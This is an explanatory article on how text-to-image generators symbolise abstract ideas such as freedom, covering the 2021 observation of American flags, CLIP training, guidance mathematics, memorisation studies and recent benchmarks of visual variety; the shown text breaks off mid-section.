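# Cultural and national bias in how image generators symbolise abstract ideas

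## What does it mean for an image generator to link freedom with America?

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Prompts can include abstract ideas such as loyalty, justice and freedom, which have no appearance of their own, so whatever the picture shows has to stand for the idea. Sometimes that symbol belongs to one country. In the best-known case, an early one, Liu and Chilton (2021) remarked in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* that the generator they were testing could connect freedom with American flags. They thought the connection intuitive, but added that it had "overtones with implicit bias".

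### The 2021 observation

Liu and Chilton, both at Columbia University, wanted to give artists and other newcomers practical advice on wording prompts, and were not looking for national symbols. They used VQGAN+CLIP, a generator that artists and programmers shared through free online notebooks in 2021. Later systems have long since surpassed it.

OpenAI trained the CLIP half of VQGAN+CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a piece of text. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers over many examples so that its output fits them better. CLIP converts any text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, and its training pushed each picture's embedding towards that of its paired text. Pictures that people often post beside a word therefore tend to end up near that word. VQGAN+CLIP starts from random noise and alters the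 image step by step to move its embedding towards the prompt's. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance element in this process, so the same prompt with a different seed produces a different picture.

The flags appeared in the last of five experiments. Liu and Chilton combined 51 subjects with 31 artistic styles in prompts of the form "SUBJECT in the style of STYLE" and generated one image for each pairing, 1,581 in total. (The paper's abstract gives 49 subjects.) The subjects included freedom, love, courage, car and ocean. Two annotators who knew art and design scored every image from 1 to 5 for how well it represented its subject and style together. More concrete subjects tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.62. The ten best-rated subjects were all concrete, while "progress" was among the worst-rated.

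Afterwards the two researchers looked through the images to see what separated the good abstract ones from the failures. They concluded that an abstract subject succeeded only when the image represented it with a symbol. Love appeared as hearts, kisses and proposals, sadness as tears and lonely figures, and relaxation as someone reclining. They counted the American flag for freedom among these successes, as an example of correct symbolism, and gave the reservation about bias half a sentence.

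This was a qualitative remark, and Liu and Chilton published no count of flags. They had only 31 pictures of freedom, one per pairing, and the score sheet had no place to record a flag or a country. They also did not compare countries or languages by giving the generator the word in French or Hindi, or by checking how often other nations' flags appeared. The paper's only cultural comparison concerns art styles. In a separate experiment, annotators gave Western styles an average score of 2.92 and non-Western styles 2.95, a difference well within chance. That is mildly reassuring about palettes and motifs, but it has no bearing on which country's emblems stand for an ideal.

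The remark is even harder to generalise because the design produced only one picture of freedom per style. In an earlier experiment, Liu and Chilton ran 144 combinations of subject and style with nine seeds each, and found that the seed alone could make a picture markedly better or worse. They advised users to generate several images before judging what a prompt returns.

The other is the style named in the prompt. The researchers abandoned prompts that named only a subject because the images were so poor, so every picture of freedom in the experiment also had a style in its prompt. Some of those styles, such as Disney, Pop art and the hippie movement, have American associations of their own, so a flag in one of these pictures may owe as much to the style as to the subject. A flag in the Andean textile or Ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock) picture would be much stronger evidence that the generator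 links freedom with America, but the paper does not identify the pictures in which the flags appeared. The remark is therefore best taken as a good hypothesis.

### Why freedom has to borrow a picture

*ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well generators draw abstract ideas, explains the difficulty by comparing the words "frog" and "loyalty". "Frog" has a fixed visual referent, a visible thing that the word picks out, so anyone can see when a generator has drawn one badly. "Loyalty" has no such referent, so Wang and colleagues worked from dictionary definitions and scored pictures of it by asking about relations, such as whether the picture suggests a lasting bond and whether one party supports the other or merely stands close by. A picture of a soldier shielding a comrade might pass, and so might one of a friend at a sickbed.

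Freedom has no set appearance. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of basic human values researchers use worldwide, defines it as freedom of action and thought. A picture could represent that with an open road, a broken chain, or a crowd in a square.

A writer or a language model can mention many associations with freedom in one sentence. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image generator cannot. Each picture has to settle on one coherent scene, with a particular subject in a particular place doing a particular thing. People differ about which scene that should be. In the cross-cultural research the paper draws on, people broadly agree that success matters, but some associate it with a career and others with sport, family duty or service to a community. Any single picture of success leaves most of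 this out. The generator must therefore "choose", but only in the sense that its output contains one thing and not another, which doesn't require deliberation.

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) uses two existing distinctions that help explain how a flag carries meaning in a picture. Pictures mostly carry meaning by resemblance, as a drawing of a cat does, whereas words carry it by convention. But some pictures, such as logos and crests, also work by convention, and then the picture is *of* one thing and *about* another. The paper's example, from the critic Roland Barthes, is a photograph of a red chequered tablecloth and fresh produce that conveys Italianness.

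A picture of the Stars and Stripes symbolises freedom only through two conventions: that the flag stands for the United States, and that the United States stands for freedom. Nobody disputes the first, but plenty of people would dispute the second. A broken chain symbolises freedom without referring to any country. Using the flag for freedom is therefore open to dispute in a way that using hearts for love is not, even though Liu and Chilton could list them side by side as the same kind of success.

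### Few symbols, an American default, and a national symbol for an ideal

Discussions of the flag example tend to run together three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

A generator can use few symbols for an ideal without linking that ideal to a country. GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in 2026, repeatedly draws freedom as a bird in flight and marriage as rings and hearts, according to Wang and colleagues, but a bird isn't specific to any nation. A generator could also link freedom with America while varying its images, for example by drawing twenty different scenes and setting every one in an American suburb.

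A separate claim is that generators fall back on American or Western settings when the prompt names no place, whether or not it involves an ideal. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study that asked people to judge generated images for cultural sensitivity, noticed that the words "standard breakfast" almost invariably produced North American bacon and eggs. Some of them accepted that a vague prompt needs a default but objected to it always being Western. A similar pattern appears in prompt revision, where a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that in all three models it examined, the United States was the context closest to the unmarked default. This kind of claim can be tested fairly directly. *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of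 Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) showed people in different countries generated images of ten common nouns, among them "house", "wedding" and "flag", and asked how well each image reflected their own surroundings.

A Western default is not necessarily an American one. An image of a wedding with a white dress and an altar would be some evidence of a Western default, but it wouldn't prove that the default is specifically American.

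The 2021 remark suggests a more specific claim than either of these, that a generator ties a particular ideal to one nation's symbols, so that a prompt for freedom produces the American flag. Establishing this would require showing that images of freedom contain American symbols more often than images of other subjects do, and more often than they contain other countries' symbols.

An American flag in a picture of freedom may reflect only how the generator draws flags by default. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) gives examples from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. When the prompt was "a photo of a flag", the flags tended to be American. Replacing the letter "A" with a Greek character that looks the same produced Greek flags, and a Cyrillic look-alike produced flags from a range of European countries. If a generator draws freedom as somebody waving a flag, and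 draws any flag as American unless the prompt indicates otherwise, it will show the Stars and Stripes for freedom even if it has no direct association between freedom and the United States.

The two cases look alike to the person who typed the prompt, but they call for different remedies. A wider range of flags would fix the problem if the generator draws too few kinds. But if it links freedom with America, it could draw every flag in the world on request and still produce the American one for "freedom".

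Comparing other ideals could help show whether an image generator links America with freedom in particular or uses American flags by default. The subjects that Liu and Chilton used included loyalty, courage, peace and victory, all of which an illustrator might well represent with a flag. If American flags appeared just as often for those, that would suggest a default. The published discussion mentions the flags only with freedom, which slightly favours a real link, but the evidence is thin because nobody counted the flags.

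### What makes the link a bias, and what makes it implicit

Representational bias is a systematic skew in which people, places or cultures a model shows, and in how it shows them. An image generator has such a skew in how it depicts freedom if pictures with American flags appear repeatedly, across seeds and wordings, out of proportion to some standard; a single such picture is not enough. It is hard to choose the standard, which might be the world's population, the habits of the system's users, or an even spread across countries.

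Researchers often separate the skew from the harm it may do. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) uses a common distinction between allocational harms, which deny a group opportunities or resources, and representational harms, which feed stereotypes about a group through unfair depictions. The paper also argues that bias is harmful only when it carries unjust stereotypes, and an American flag in a picture of freedom hardly stereotypes anyone.

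Linking freedom with America can be an example of what *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) calls "erasure", which means failing to show what is distinctive about a group by giving it the symbols of another, usually dominant, culture. For example, a South African teacher might want a picture of freedom for a classroom wall. Her country has its own images of freedom, such as the long queues of voters in 1994. If the generator returns the Stars and Stripes, the picture doesn't insult her, but it shows another nation's history where it could have shown hers. Whether the link is a fault at all is disputed, since many people make it too.

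"Implicit" here means that the link is present though nobody asked for it. A generator that produces an American flag for "American freedom" has followed an instruction, but if the prompt is just "freedom", the generator has added the country. Prompts often leave out details that a picture needs. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of "a man counting money in a car". The look of the banknotes, the licence plate and the side the steering wheel is on all depend on the country. The prompt specifies none of these, but a realistic picture can hardly leave them blank, so the generator fills them in, and the user and developer may not have intended the result. Psychologists use "implicit bias" somewhat differently, to mean an attitude that a person holds without being aware of it. A generator can produce the flag without having any attitude towards America.

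*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea measurable. It uses the term "visual value leakage" for cases in which a generator fills in what a neutral prompt leaves open, and does so with a consistent leaning. For example, a prompt might ask for a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. The picture could show the teacher lecturing to raised hands or bending down to listen to a pupil, and either would fit the prompt. If the generator consistently shows the attentive teacher, it is supplying a view of authority that the prompt did not contain.

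For an image generator to link freedom with America, it must consistently add American imagery to prompts that don't already suggest it. Lyu and colleagues screened their 2,953 draft scenarios for wording that already favoured one side, and discarded 180. One of their examples is a prompt about rewarding "excellent work performance", which brings in an ideal of achievement. By that standard, "freedom in the style of the hippie movement" is a doubtful prompt for testing the link with America, while "freedom" alone would be a fair one. The 2021 experiment doesn't show whether VQGAN+CLIP made the link consistently, because a flag in two of the 31 pictures would have prompted the same remark as a flag in all of them.

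## How does a generator turn an abstract word into a picture?

Since about 2022, most image generators have worked in two stages. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, then a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture that matches those embeddings. Either stage can introduce a flag into a picture of freedom, as can the language model that first rewrites the prompt in many commercial products. Companies publish little about their newest systems, so most of the evidence comes from open models, which researchers can inspect and alter.

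### Training the text encoder

CLIP, which steered the generator behind the 2021 flags, also supplied the text encoder for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and for early versions of the open generator Stable Diffusion. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP. The researchers first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because people write very different captions for similar pictures. They got better results with the easier task of matching each picture in a large batch with its own caption.

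A batch holds N pictures and their N captions, and for CLIP N was 32,768. Let sᵢⱼ stand for the cosine similarity between the embeddings of picture i and caption j, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training minimises

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability of picking the right caption for picture i from the batch, and the second contains the probability of picking the right picture for caption i. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Researchers call this method contrastive training because the loss falls when matching pairs move together and mismatched pairs move apart.

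The training objective doesn't take into account what a caption means. If somebody posts a photograph of a rally with the caption "fighting for our freedom", training draws the two embeddings together, whether the flags in the photograph express the idea or just happened to be there. The true picture also has to score higher than 32,767 others, so a less common feature helps distinguish it much more than one that many pictures share, such as blue sky. When a loss of this kind is minimised, the similarity score equals the logarithm of p(x|c)/p(x), up to a constant. This ratio measures how much more often picture x appears with caption c than in general.

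The word "freedom" appears beside pictures of flags, birds, motorcycles and prison gates, so its embedding should end up fairly close to all of them but not very close to any. CLIP's training data probably included plenty of examples of the word. Radford and colleagues collected image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so it favours English captions.

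### From an embedding to a picture

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having a neural network estimate that noise from each noisy picture and the embedding of its caption. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated noise and the added noise, at every level from faint to total. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates.

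The caption's embedding goes into the network at every step. In Stable Diffusion, it enters through cross-attention layers, where each region of the emerging picture uses the embeddings of the individual words. DALL-E 2 also has a component called the prior, which converts the caption's CLIP embedding into the CLIP embedding of a plausible picture before image generation starts. For the prompt "freedom", the prior may partly determine whether the picture shows a flag or a bird.

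Early in generation, the picture is almost all noise and could still become many things. The prompt "frog" rules out most of them, while "freedom" rules out far fewer. The random starting noise pushes the process towards one of the remaining possibilities, so changing the seed can produce a flag instead of a bird. Over many seeds, a well-trained model should reproduce p(x|c), the mix of pictures that went with such captions in training. If flags appeared in 30% of those pictures, they should appear in about 30% of the output.

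### National associations in the text encoder

Look-alike Greek and Cyrillic letters in the prompt changed the nationality of DALL-E 2's flags, which helps show which stage carries a national association. The diffusion stage receives the prompt only as embeddings, so the change must have passed through the text encoding.

That demonstration used only four pictures per prompt. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, by Struppek and colleagues, gives stronger evidence from Stable Diffusion 1.5, also from 2022. The researchers took the embedding of a Korean or Arabic character, subtracted that of the Latin "o" it resembles, and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures took on Korean or Arabic features, though the prompt's wording hadn't changed. The researchers then retrained the text encoder alone, for 500 steps, to treat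 five look-alikes as their Latin counterparts. This removed nearly all of the cultural shift and hardly changed a standard measure of image quality (17.05 before, 17.22 after, where lower is better).

Struppek and colleagues also tested the CLIP encoder without generating pictures. It placed characters from all five non-Latin scripts they tried significantly closer than Latin characters to words for the matching region, such as "Athens" for Greek letters. A version of CLIP trained on text in a hundred languages showed no significant effect.

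This shows that a text encoder can carry national associations strong enough to decide what the picture shows. But a stray Greek letter in an English sentence is an unusually strong hint, so the result doesn't establish that the encoding of "freedom" carries an American association. The retraining doesn't explain the American default either, because it only made the look-alikes behave like Latin letters, and a prompt in Latin letters had already produced American flags. When a prompt names no country, the default could come from the encoder, the diffusion model or both.

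### Guidance favours the most distinctive motif

Most diffusion models don't simply reproduce p(x|c). A setting known as guidance pushes each picture to fit the prompt more strongly. The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the caption at random, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with a caption and without one. At each step of generation, the program takes the estimate without the caption and adds w times the difference that the caption makes:

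guided estimate = ε(z) + w [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy picture and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary sampling (this is 0 on Ho and Salimans's scale). When w is above 1, pictures match the prompt better but often vary less, and their colours can become oversaturated, as Jiang and Ma (2026) note in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for the newer FLUX.2 (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*).

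The method aims at the distribution

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x) [p(x|c) / p(x)]^w

where p(x) is how often picture x occurs when there is no prompt. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(c|x), the probability of the caption given the picture. Guidance therefore favours pictures from which somebody could guess the prompt.

An invented example shows how this can affect pictures of "freedom". Suppose every picture contains a flag, a bird, a broken chain or something else, with the frequencies in the first two columns of numbers.

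| Motif | Share of all pictures | Share given "freedom" | Ratio | Share at w = 3 | Share at w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 2% | 30% | 15 | 76% | 97% |
| Bird | 5% | 30% | 6 | 12% | 0.3% |
| Broken chain | 1% | 10% | 10 | 11% | 2% |
| Other | 92% | 30% | 0.33 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At w = 3 the flag's weight is 0.02 × 15³, or 67.5. The bird's is 0.05 × 6³, or 10.8, and the chain's is 0.01 × 10³, or 10. "Other" gets about 0.03. Dividing each by the total of 88.3 gives the shares in the table.

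Flags and birds were equally common in pictures of freedom before guidance, but flags end up six times as common because they are rarer in other pictures. At w = 7.5 the broken chain also overtakes the bird, which had been three times as frequent. Guidance favours the most distinctive motif, not necessarily the most frequent one. Adding flags to the training data could therefore reduce the number of flags drawn for freedom. If flags made up 5% of all pictures, as birds do, and still 30% of those about freedom, their share at w = 3 would be about 34%.

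In theory, the formula also means that guidance magnifies an association between freedom and America, but not a general tendency to draw flags as American. Suppose that 60% of all flags in the training pictures are American, and so are 60% of the flags in pictures of freedom. American and other flags then have the same ratio, and guidance leaves the split at 60 to 40 at any setting. But if 70% of the flags in pictures of freedom are American, the American share rises to about 85% at w = 3.

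Experiments on gender support the general lesson. Kim and colleagues generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between settings. Guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of the cases tested for mostly male US occupations, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of those for mostly female ones. They traced part of this imbalance to the pictures the model produces without a prompt. These show more women than men, so a prompted picture stands out more from them if it shows a man. When they shifted this baseline towards men, the imbalance shrank. They did not test national symbols.

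A real generator's results would differ from the figures in the worked example, because real samplers only approximate the formula. The program applies guidance separately at each level of noise, and the combined result is not a sample from p_w. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, analyse guidance as an alternation between ordinary denoising steps and small corrections towards the formula's target. They also show that two standard samplers with the same guidance produce different distributions, neither of which is p_w.

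Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, measured how guidance affects the pictures a FLUX model produces. They chose prompts whose unguided pictures split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right, and reused the same 512 starting noises at each guidance setting. As guidance rose, one version became more common, though the other never disappeared. According to the paper, the more common version is the one the model produces when the starting noise is close to zero.

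A real generator is unlikely to reach the example's 97% flags, because the loss of variety has a limit. But the formula would have left the left-facing and right-facing pictures about even, since direction is unrelated to the prompt, and the sampler still favoured one direction. Guidance might likewise push a generator towards American flags even if they have no special tie to freedom. Comparing high and low guidance would therefore be a weaker test of a real association than the formula implies.

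Some recent models have no guidance step. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) presents a training method that makes the step unnecessary. In a two-dimensional toy example, guided samples bunched in the middle of the data, while samples from the new method covered more of it. Other developers train a second model to imitate the guided output of a first. The second model has no guidance step, but its output can still be narrowed in the same way.

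### Remembered pictures and general associations

A generator might draw an American flag for freedom because it is reproducing a particular famous picture, or because flags in general were paired with the word in its training data. Two studies from 2025 examined how much generators depend on famous pictures.

In *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, Van Noord and Garcia (2025) used 26 famous news and documentary photographs, including *Migrant Mother* and *Tank Man*. All 26 are in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web images that developers have used to train Stable Diffusion. They gave two versions of Stable Diffusion three prompts for each photograph: its name, "a photograph of" followed by its name, and a description of the scene. They generated 50 pictures per prompt with each version, 7,800 in all.

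They then ran the newer model's pictures through a detector that estimates which training images influenced a generated one, using a database of a million images plus the 26 famous photographs. For each kind of prompt that used the name, the famous photograph passed a low threshold of 1% probability in 8 of 26 cases. For prompts that used a description, it passed in 18. Even these scores partly reflect similar subject matter, since some of the matched pictures had quite different compositions.

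Eight volunteers judged a sample of pictures from the same model. They said they recognised the source photograph for 13% of the pictures generated from names and 26% of those generated from descriptions. When choosing the historical context from five options, they were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. So the pictures often suggested the right sort of event even when the volunteers didn't recognise the photograph.

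Dorothea Lange's 1936 photograph *Migrant Mother* shows a woman with her children, but prompts with the word "migrant" always produced somebody with a dark skin tone, and none of the volunteers recognised the photograph in the results. Van Noord and Garcia conclude that common associations with the word override any influence the famous photograph has.

*Raising the Flag on Iwo Jima*, Joe Rosenthal's 1945 photograph of US marines raising an American flag, was the only image with a consistently strong influence in the detector's scores, with between 33 and 60 out of 100 on all three kinds of prompt. The Soviet counterpart from the same year, *Raising a Flag over the Reichstag*, passed the threshold only when the prompt described the scene, with a score of 6.4. Volunteers recognised 43% of the Iwo Jima pictures and none of the Reichstag ones, though they recognised some others more often, such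 as those based on *A Man on the Moon* (86% for the name and 71% for the description). A single pair of photographs is limited evidence, and the prompts contained the words "Iwo Jima", which few other captions share.

In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) studied titles instead. Given "The Dark Side of the Moon", generators tend to draw a prism splitting light, as on the Pink Floyd album cover, rather than a lunar landscape. The researchers call this link between words and a well-known image "multimodal iconicity". They tested five models on 767 titles with entries in more than 20 language editions of Wikipedia and its sister projects. Of these, 374 had one standard image, such as a painting or an album cover, and 393 were films and series with many images.

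They measured recognition and copying separately. A picture counted as recognisable if its CLIP embedding had a similarity above 0.7 to that of a reference image. To detect copying, they cut each recognisable picture into 16 patches and counted those that closely matched any patch of the original. For works with one standard image, the models produced at least one recognisable picture for 40% to 62% of titles. For films and series the range was 68% to 87%, but a picture could qualify by resembling any of up to 50 stills or posters. On average, 11% to 29% of the patches in recognisable pictures matched, so the models mostly recomposed famous images rather than duplicating them.

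These rates look much higher than the 13% and 26% that van Noord and Garcia found, but the standards differ. Van Noord and Garcia's newer model produced pictures with an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.65 to 0.74, depending on the prompt. Many would presumably have passed a threshold of 0.7, yet the volunteers did not recognise most of them. The CLIP test seems easier to pass, so the higher rates probably overstate what a person would notice.

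When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic replaced a key word in each title with a synonym, as in "The Shriek" for "The Scream", the models still recognised between 12% and 34% of the titles they had recognised before, so the exact words evidently matter a great deal. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, recognition rose with the distinctiveness of the title, meaning its distance from other captions in a sample of web data (a correlation of 0.50 for works with one image and 0.44 for the rest). The number of related images in the sample mattered less. "The Kiss" and "Wish You Were Here" occur often in captions, but so do many similar phrases, and the model almost never produced the famous painting or album cover.

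"Freedom" is a common word in all sorts of captions, so, like "The Kiss", it probably doesn't call up any one picture. A more distinctive title, such as "The Dark Side of the Moon" or *Liberty Leading the People*, has a better chance of doing so. Van Noord and Garcia borrow a distinction from the media scholar David Perlmutter between discrete icons, which are single famous images, and generic icons, which are familiar kinds of scene, such as a polar bear on melting ice. Their study covered only discrete icons, but they suspect that generators have learned generic ones too. A waving flag or a bird against the sun would fit that description. If generators have learned such scenes, removing a few famous photographs from the training data would do little to change them.

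### When a language model chooses the object

Metonymy is naming one thing to mean another associated with it, as when "Hollywood" means the film industry. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (Ghosh, Liu and Jiang, 2026) applies the idea to pictures that evoke a concept through associated things without showing it. A canvas and brushes suggest an artist, and a courtroom suggests a judge. The paper describes this using a scheme from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which a visible sign connects a concept to the idea that forms in a viewer's mind. That idea depends on the viewer, which is why a national flag conveys freedom to some people and not to others.

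Ghosh and colleagues point out that a sentence usually relies on one such link, whereas a picture can use several at once. The worked example is limited in this respect, because a real picture of freedom might combine a flag, a bird and a sunrise.

In their method, a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, lists concrete things that people associate with the concept and then describes a scene containing some of them. If the description names the concept, the program discards it and requests another. Stable Diffusion 3.5 then draws the scene. Human judges found that 84.3% of a sample of 1,000 pictures evoked the concept without showing it, compared with 41.2% when the image model received only the concept word. On multiple-choice questions that required identifying the concept from such a picture, people scored 86.9%, while the best of the vision-language models tested, which date from 2024 and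 2025, scored 65.9%.

*Text-to-Image Generation for Abstract Concepts* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of this approach. When the researchers typed words such as "morality" or "fairness" into the generators of the time, they often got distorted lettering that resembled the word. To address this, their method first picks a dictionary definition, because a word like "energy" has several meanings. A language model then turns the concept into physical objects, such as a deflating balloon for "shrinkage", and adds a suitable visual style drawn from prompts that users had rated highly.

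Three people rated the pictures for 57 concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. Pictures made from the word alone scored 1.86, and adding the definition raised the score to 2.60. When a language model wrote the prompt from the definition, the score rose to 3.34, and the full method reached 3.80. Most of the gain came from spelling out the meaning and letting a language model write the scene. The test used few raters and Stable Diffusion 2, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current generators, which can draw a recognisable picture of freedom from the word alone.

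The object a language model chooses to represent an abstract word can carry cultural associations. For "government", the method of Liao and colleagues produced a magnificent castle and a king on a throne, although the dictionary defined the word only as the system by which a political unit is governed, which doesn't imply a monarchy. Similarly, if a language model described freedom as "a crowd waving American flags", it would set the nationality before the image model drew anything. The picture would look the same if the image model had added the flags itself, so researchers need to see the rewritten prompt to tell which model introduced them.

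## What do recent models draw for freedom and other ideals?

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-Image-2 for three pictures of freedom and got released birds and people with open arms. They describe no American flag. This is the closest recent counterpart to the 2021 observation, but three pictures are too few to show that newer generators have dropped the link between freedom and America. A model that put a flag in a third of its pictures of freedom would still produce three without one about 30% of the time.

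Recent research shows much more about how narrowly generators depict ideals than about whose symbols they use. Two large studies from 2026 both found that models repeat a handful of scenes for each idea, though the studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

### Scoring pictures of 150 abstract words

Wang and colleagues built ACVA-Bench, a test covering 150 abstract concepts. They chose 25 from each of six categories, using a list of 503 Chinese abstract nouns that earlier researchers had rated on 19 psychological dimensions. Freedom falls under "quality, mentality, and belief", along with loyalty and faith. They gave six models each word and asked for a text-free image expressing it, without suggesting an object, scene or style. Each model drew every concept three times, for a total of 2,700 pictures. Wang and colleagues used all six models through online services, which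 may have rewritten the prompts out of view, so the results may not reflect the image models alone.

The paper prints the prompt in English but describes the concepts as Chinese words with English translations, so it is unclear whether the models were given "freedom" or the Chinese *ziyou*. This matters a good deal for national symbols, because captions containing the Chinese word probably accompany different pictures from captions containing the English one. If the prompt used *ziyou*, the birds in the results would be weak evidence of what an American or British user gets.

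A language model drafted the scoring questions from dictionary definitions, and seven linguistics graduate students revised them and weighted them by importance. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then rated each picture on each question as 0 (not expressed), 0.5 (partly expressed) or 1 (fully expressed). The picture's score is the weighted average

S = Σ w·r / Σ w

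where r is the rating on a question and w is that question's weight. Suppose a concept has three questions with weights 3, 2 and 1, and a picture gets ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0. Its score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. The pass mark is 0.6, so this picture would pass although it misses one part of the meaning altogether.

GPT-Image-2 passed most often, and far more often than the worst model. The last three columns of the table are about variety, which the next part explains.

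| Model | Pictures that passed | Concepts in the low-variety group (of 150) | Concepts with pseudo-diversity | Metaphor entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 112 | 6.0% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 49 | 20.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 65 | 12.0% | 0.92 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 19 | 14.7% | 1.28 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 26 | 10.7% | 1.15 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 37 | 31.3% | 0.97 |

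Scores also varied by the kind of concept. Physical and spatial concepts had the highest average score, 0.64, and concepts of interpersonal communication the lowest, 0.36. "Dream" and "color" had nearly perfect scores, while "excuse" and "disagreement" scored below 0.2. An excuse is hard to show in a picture because it depends on what somebody says and why. Freedom's category scored 0.50, near the overall average.

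The scores for individual pictures are fairly rough. Three people rated 90 of the images, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, but the automatic ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.36. That is too weak to show whether one picture of freedom is better than another, but error of this size seems unlikely to explain a difference between 90% and 10%. The automatic judge belongs to the same model family as the two Qwen generators, but they came third and fifth, so there is no obvious sign of bias towards them.

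### Good pictures of the same thing

A generator can pass every time with the same picture, so Wang and colleagues measured how much the three pictures that a model drew for each concept varied. They calculated the average distance between the image embeddings, which reflects how different the pictures look. They also had a vision-language model describe the central metaphor of each picture in words, and measured the distance between the embeddings of those descriptions.

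The two measures can give different results. A watercolour dove over the sea, a photograph of an eagle above a canyon and a paper bird leaving its cage look quite different, but all three represent freedom as a bird. Wang and colleagues call it pseudo-diversity when images vary in appearance but share a metaphor. It occurred in 15.8% of the 900 combinations of model and concept, and in nearly a third of those for NextStep-1.1. A test that compared only appearance would likewise credit a generator with variety for drawing an American flag on a porch, at a rally and in an oil painting.

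Metaphor entropy measures how much the metaphors vary across a set of pictures. With three pictures, it is 0 bits if they all share a metaphor, 0.92 if two do and 1.58 if all three differ. GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.52 bits, so it quite often used one metaphor for all three pictures. For marriage, for example, it drew rings and hearts but left out a couple's daily life.

GPT-Image-2 fell into the low-variety group for 112 of the 150 concepts, compared with an average of about 51 per model. In this group, both the images and the metaphors are less varied than the median for all 900 model-concept combinations. Some combinations would fall below the median however varied the models were, so the comparison shows that GPT-Image-2 is much narrower than the other five models, but not how narrow it is by any outside standard.

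Across the 900 combinations, those that scored higher for expressing the concept tended to have less varied images, though the correlation was weak (−0.286). Across the averages of the six models, it was −0.886, so much of the pattern comes from differences between models. Failure can also produce variety, since a model that can't depict "loyalty" might return two people on a bench, then a sunset, then a dog, and these would count as varied. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a generator has to give up variety as it gets better at expressing ideas.

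Wang and colleagues repeated the variety analysis on the 440 combinations in which at least two pictures had passed. Metaphor entropy fell from 0.97 for the full set to 0.76, and the average image distance shrank by about a tenth. This would be expected if failed pictures had added some of the variety. The share of combinations with pseudo-diversity hardly changed, at 15.5%. However, the smaller set contains 136 concepts for GPT-Image-2 and only 15 for NextStep-1.1, so the lower variety could also reflect the greater weight of GPT-Image-2, which is unusually repetitive.

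The benchmark also tests whether pictures of closely related ideas can be told apart. A vision-language model correctly identified which of two similar words a picture represented 81.5% of the time, but it did no better than chance on "oath" and "promise", because both words produced clasped hands, rings and raised palms. Freedom was not in any of the 30 pairs, so the test does not show whether its narrow imagery is also specific to it. A white bird in a bright sky could just as well mean peace or hope.

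### Counting the scenes behind a value

Three pictures per concept are too few to measure a habit well, though they can reveal one. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues generated 50 per prompt. They started from the 56 items in Schwartz's theory of basic values, added related ones to reach 70, and wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image each drew all 140 prompts, for a total of 28,000 pictures.

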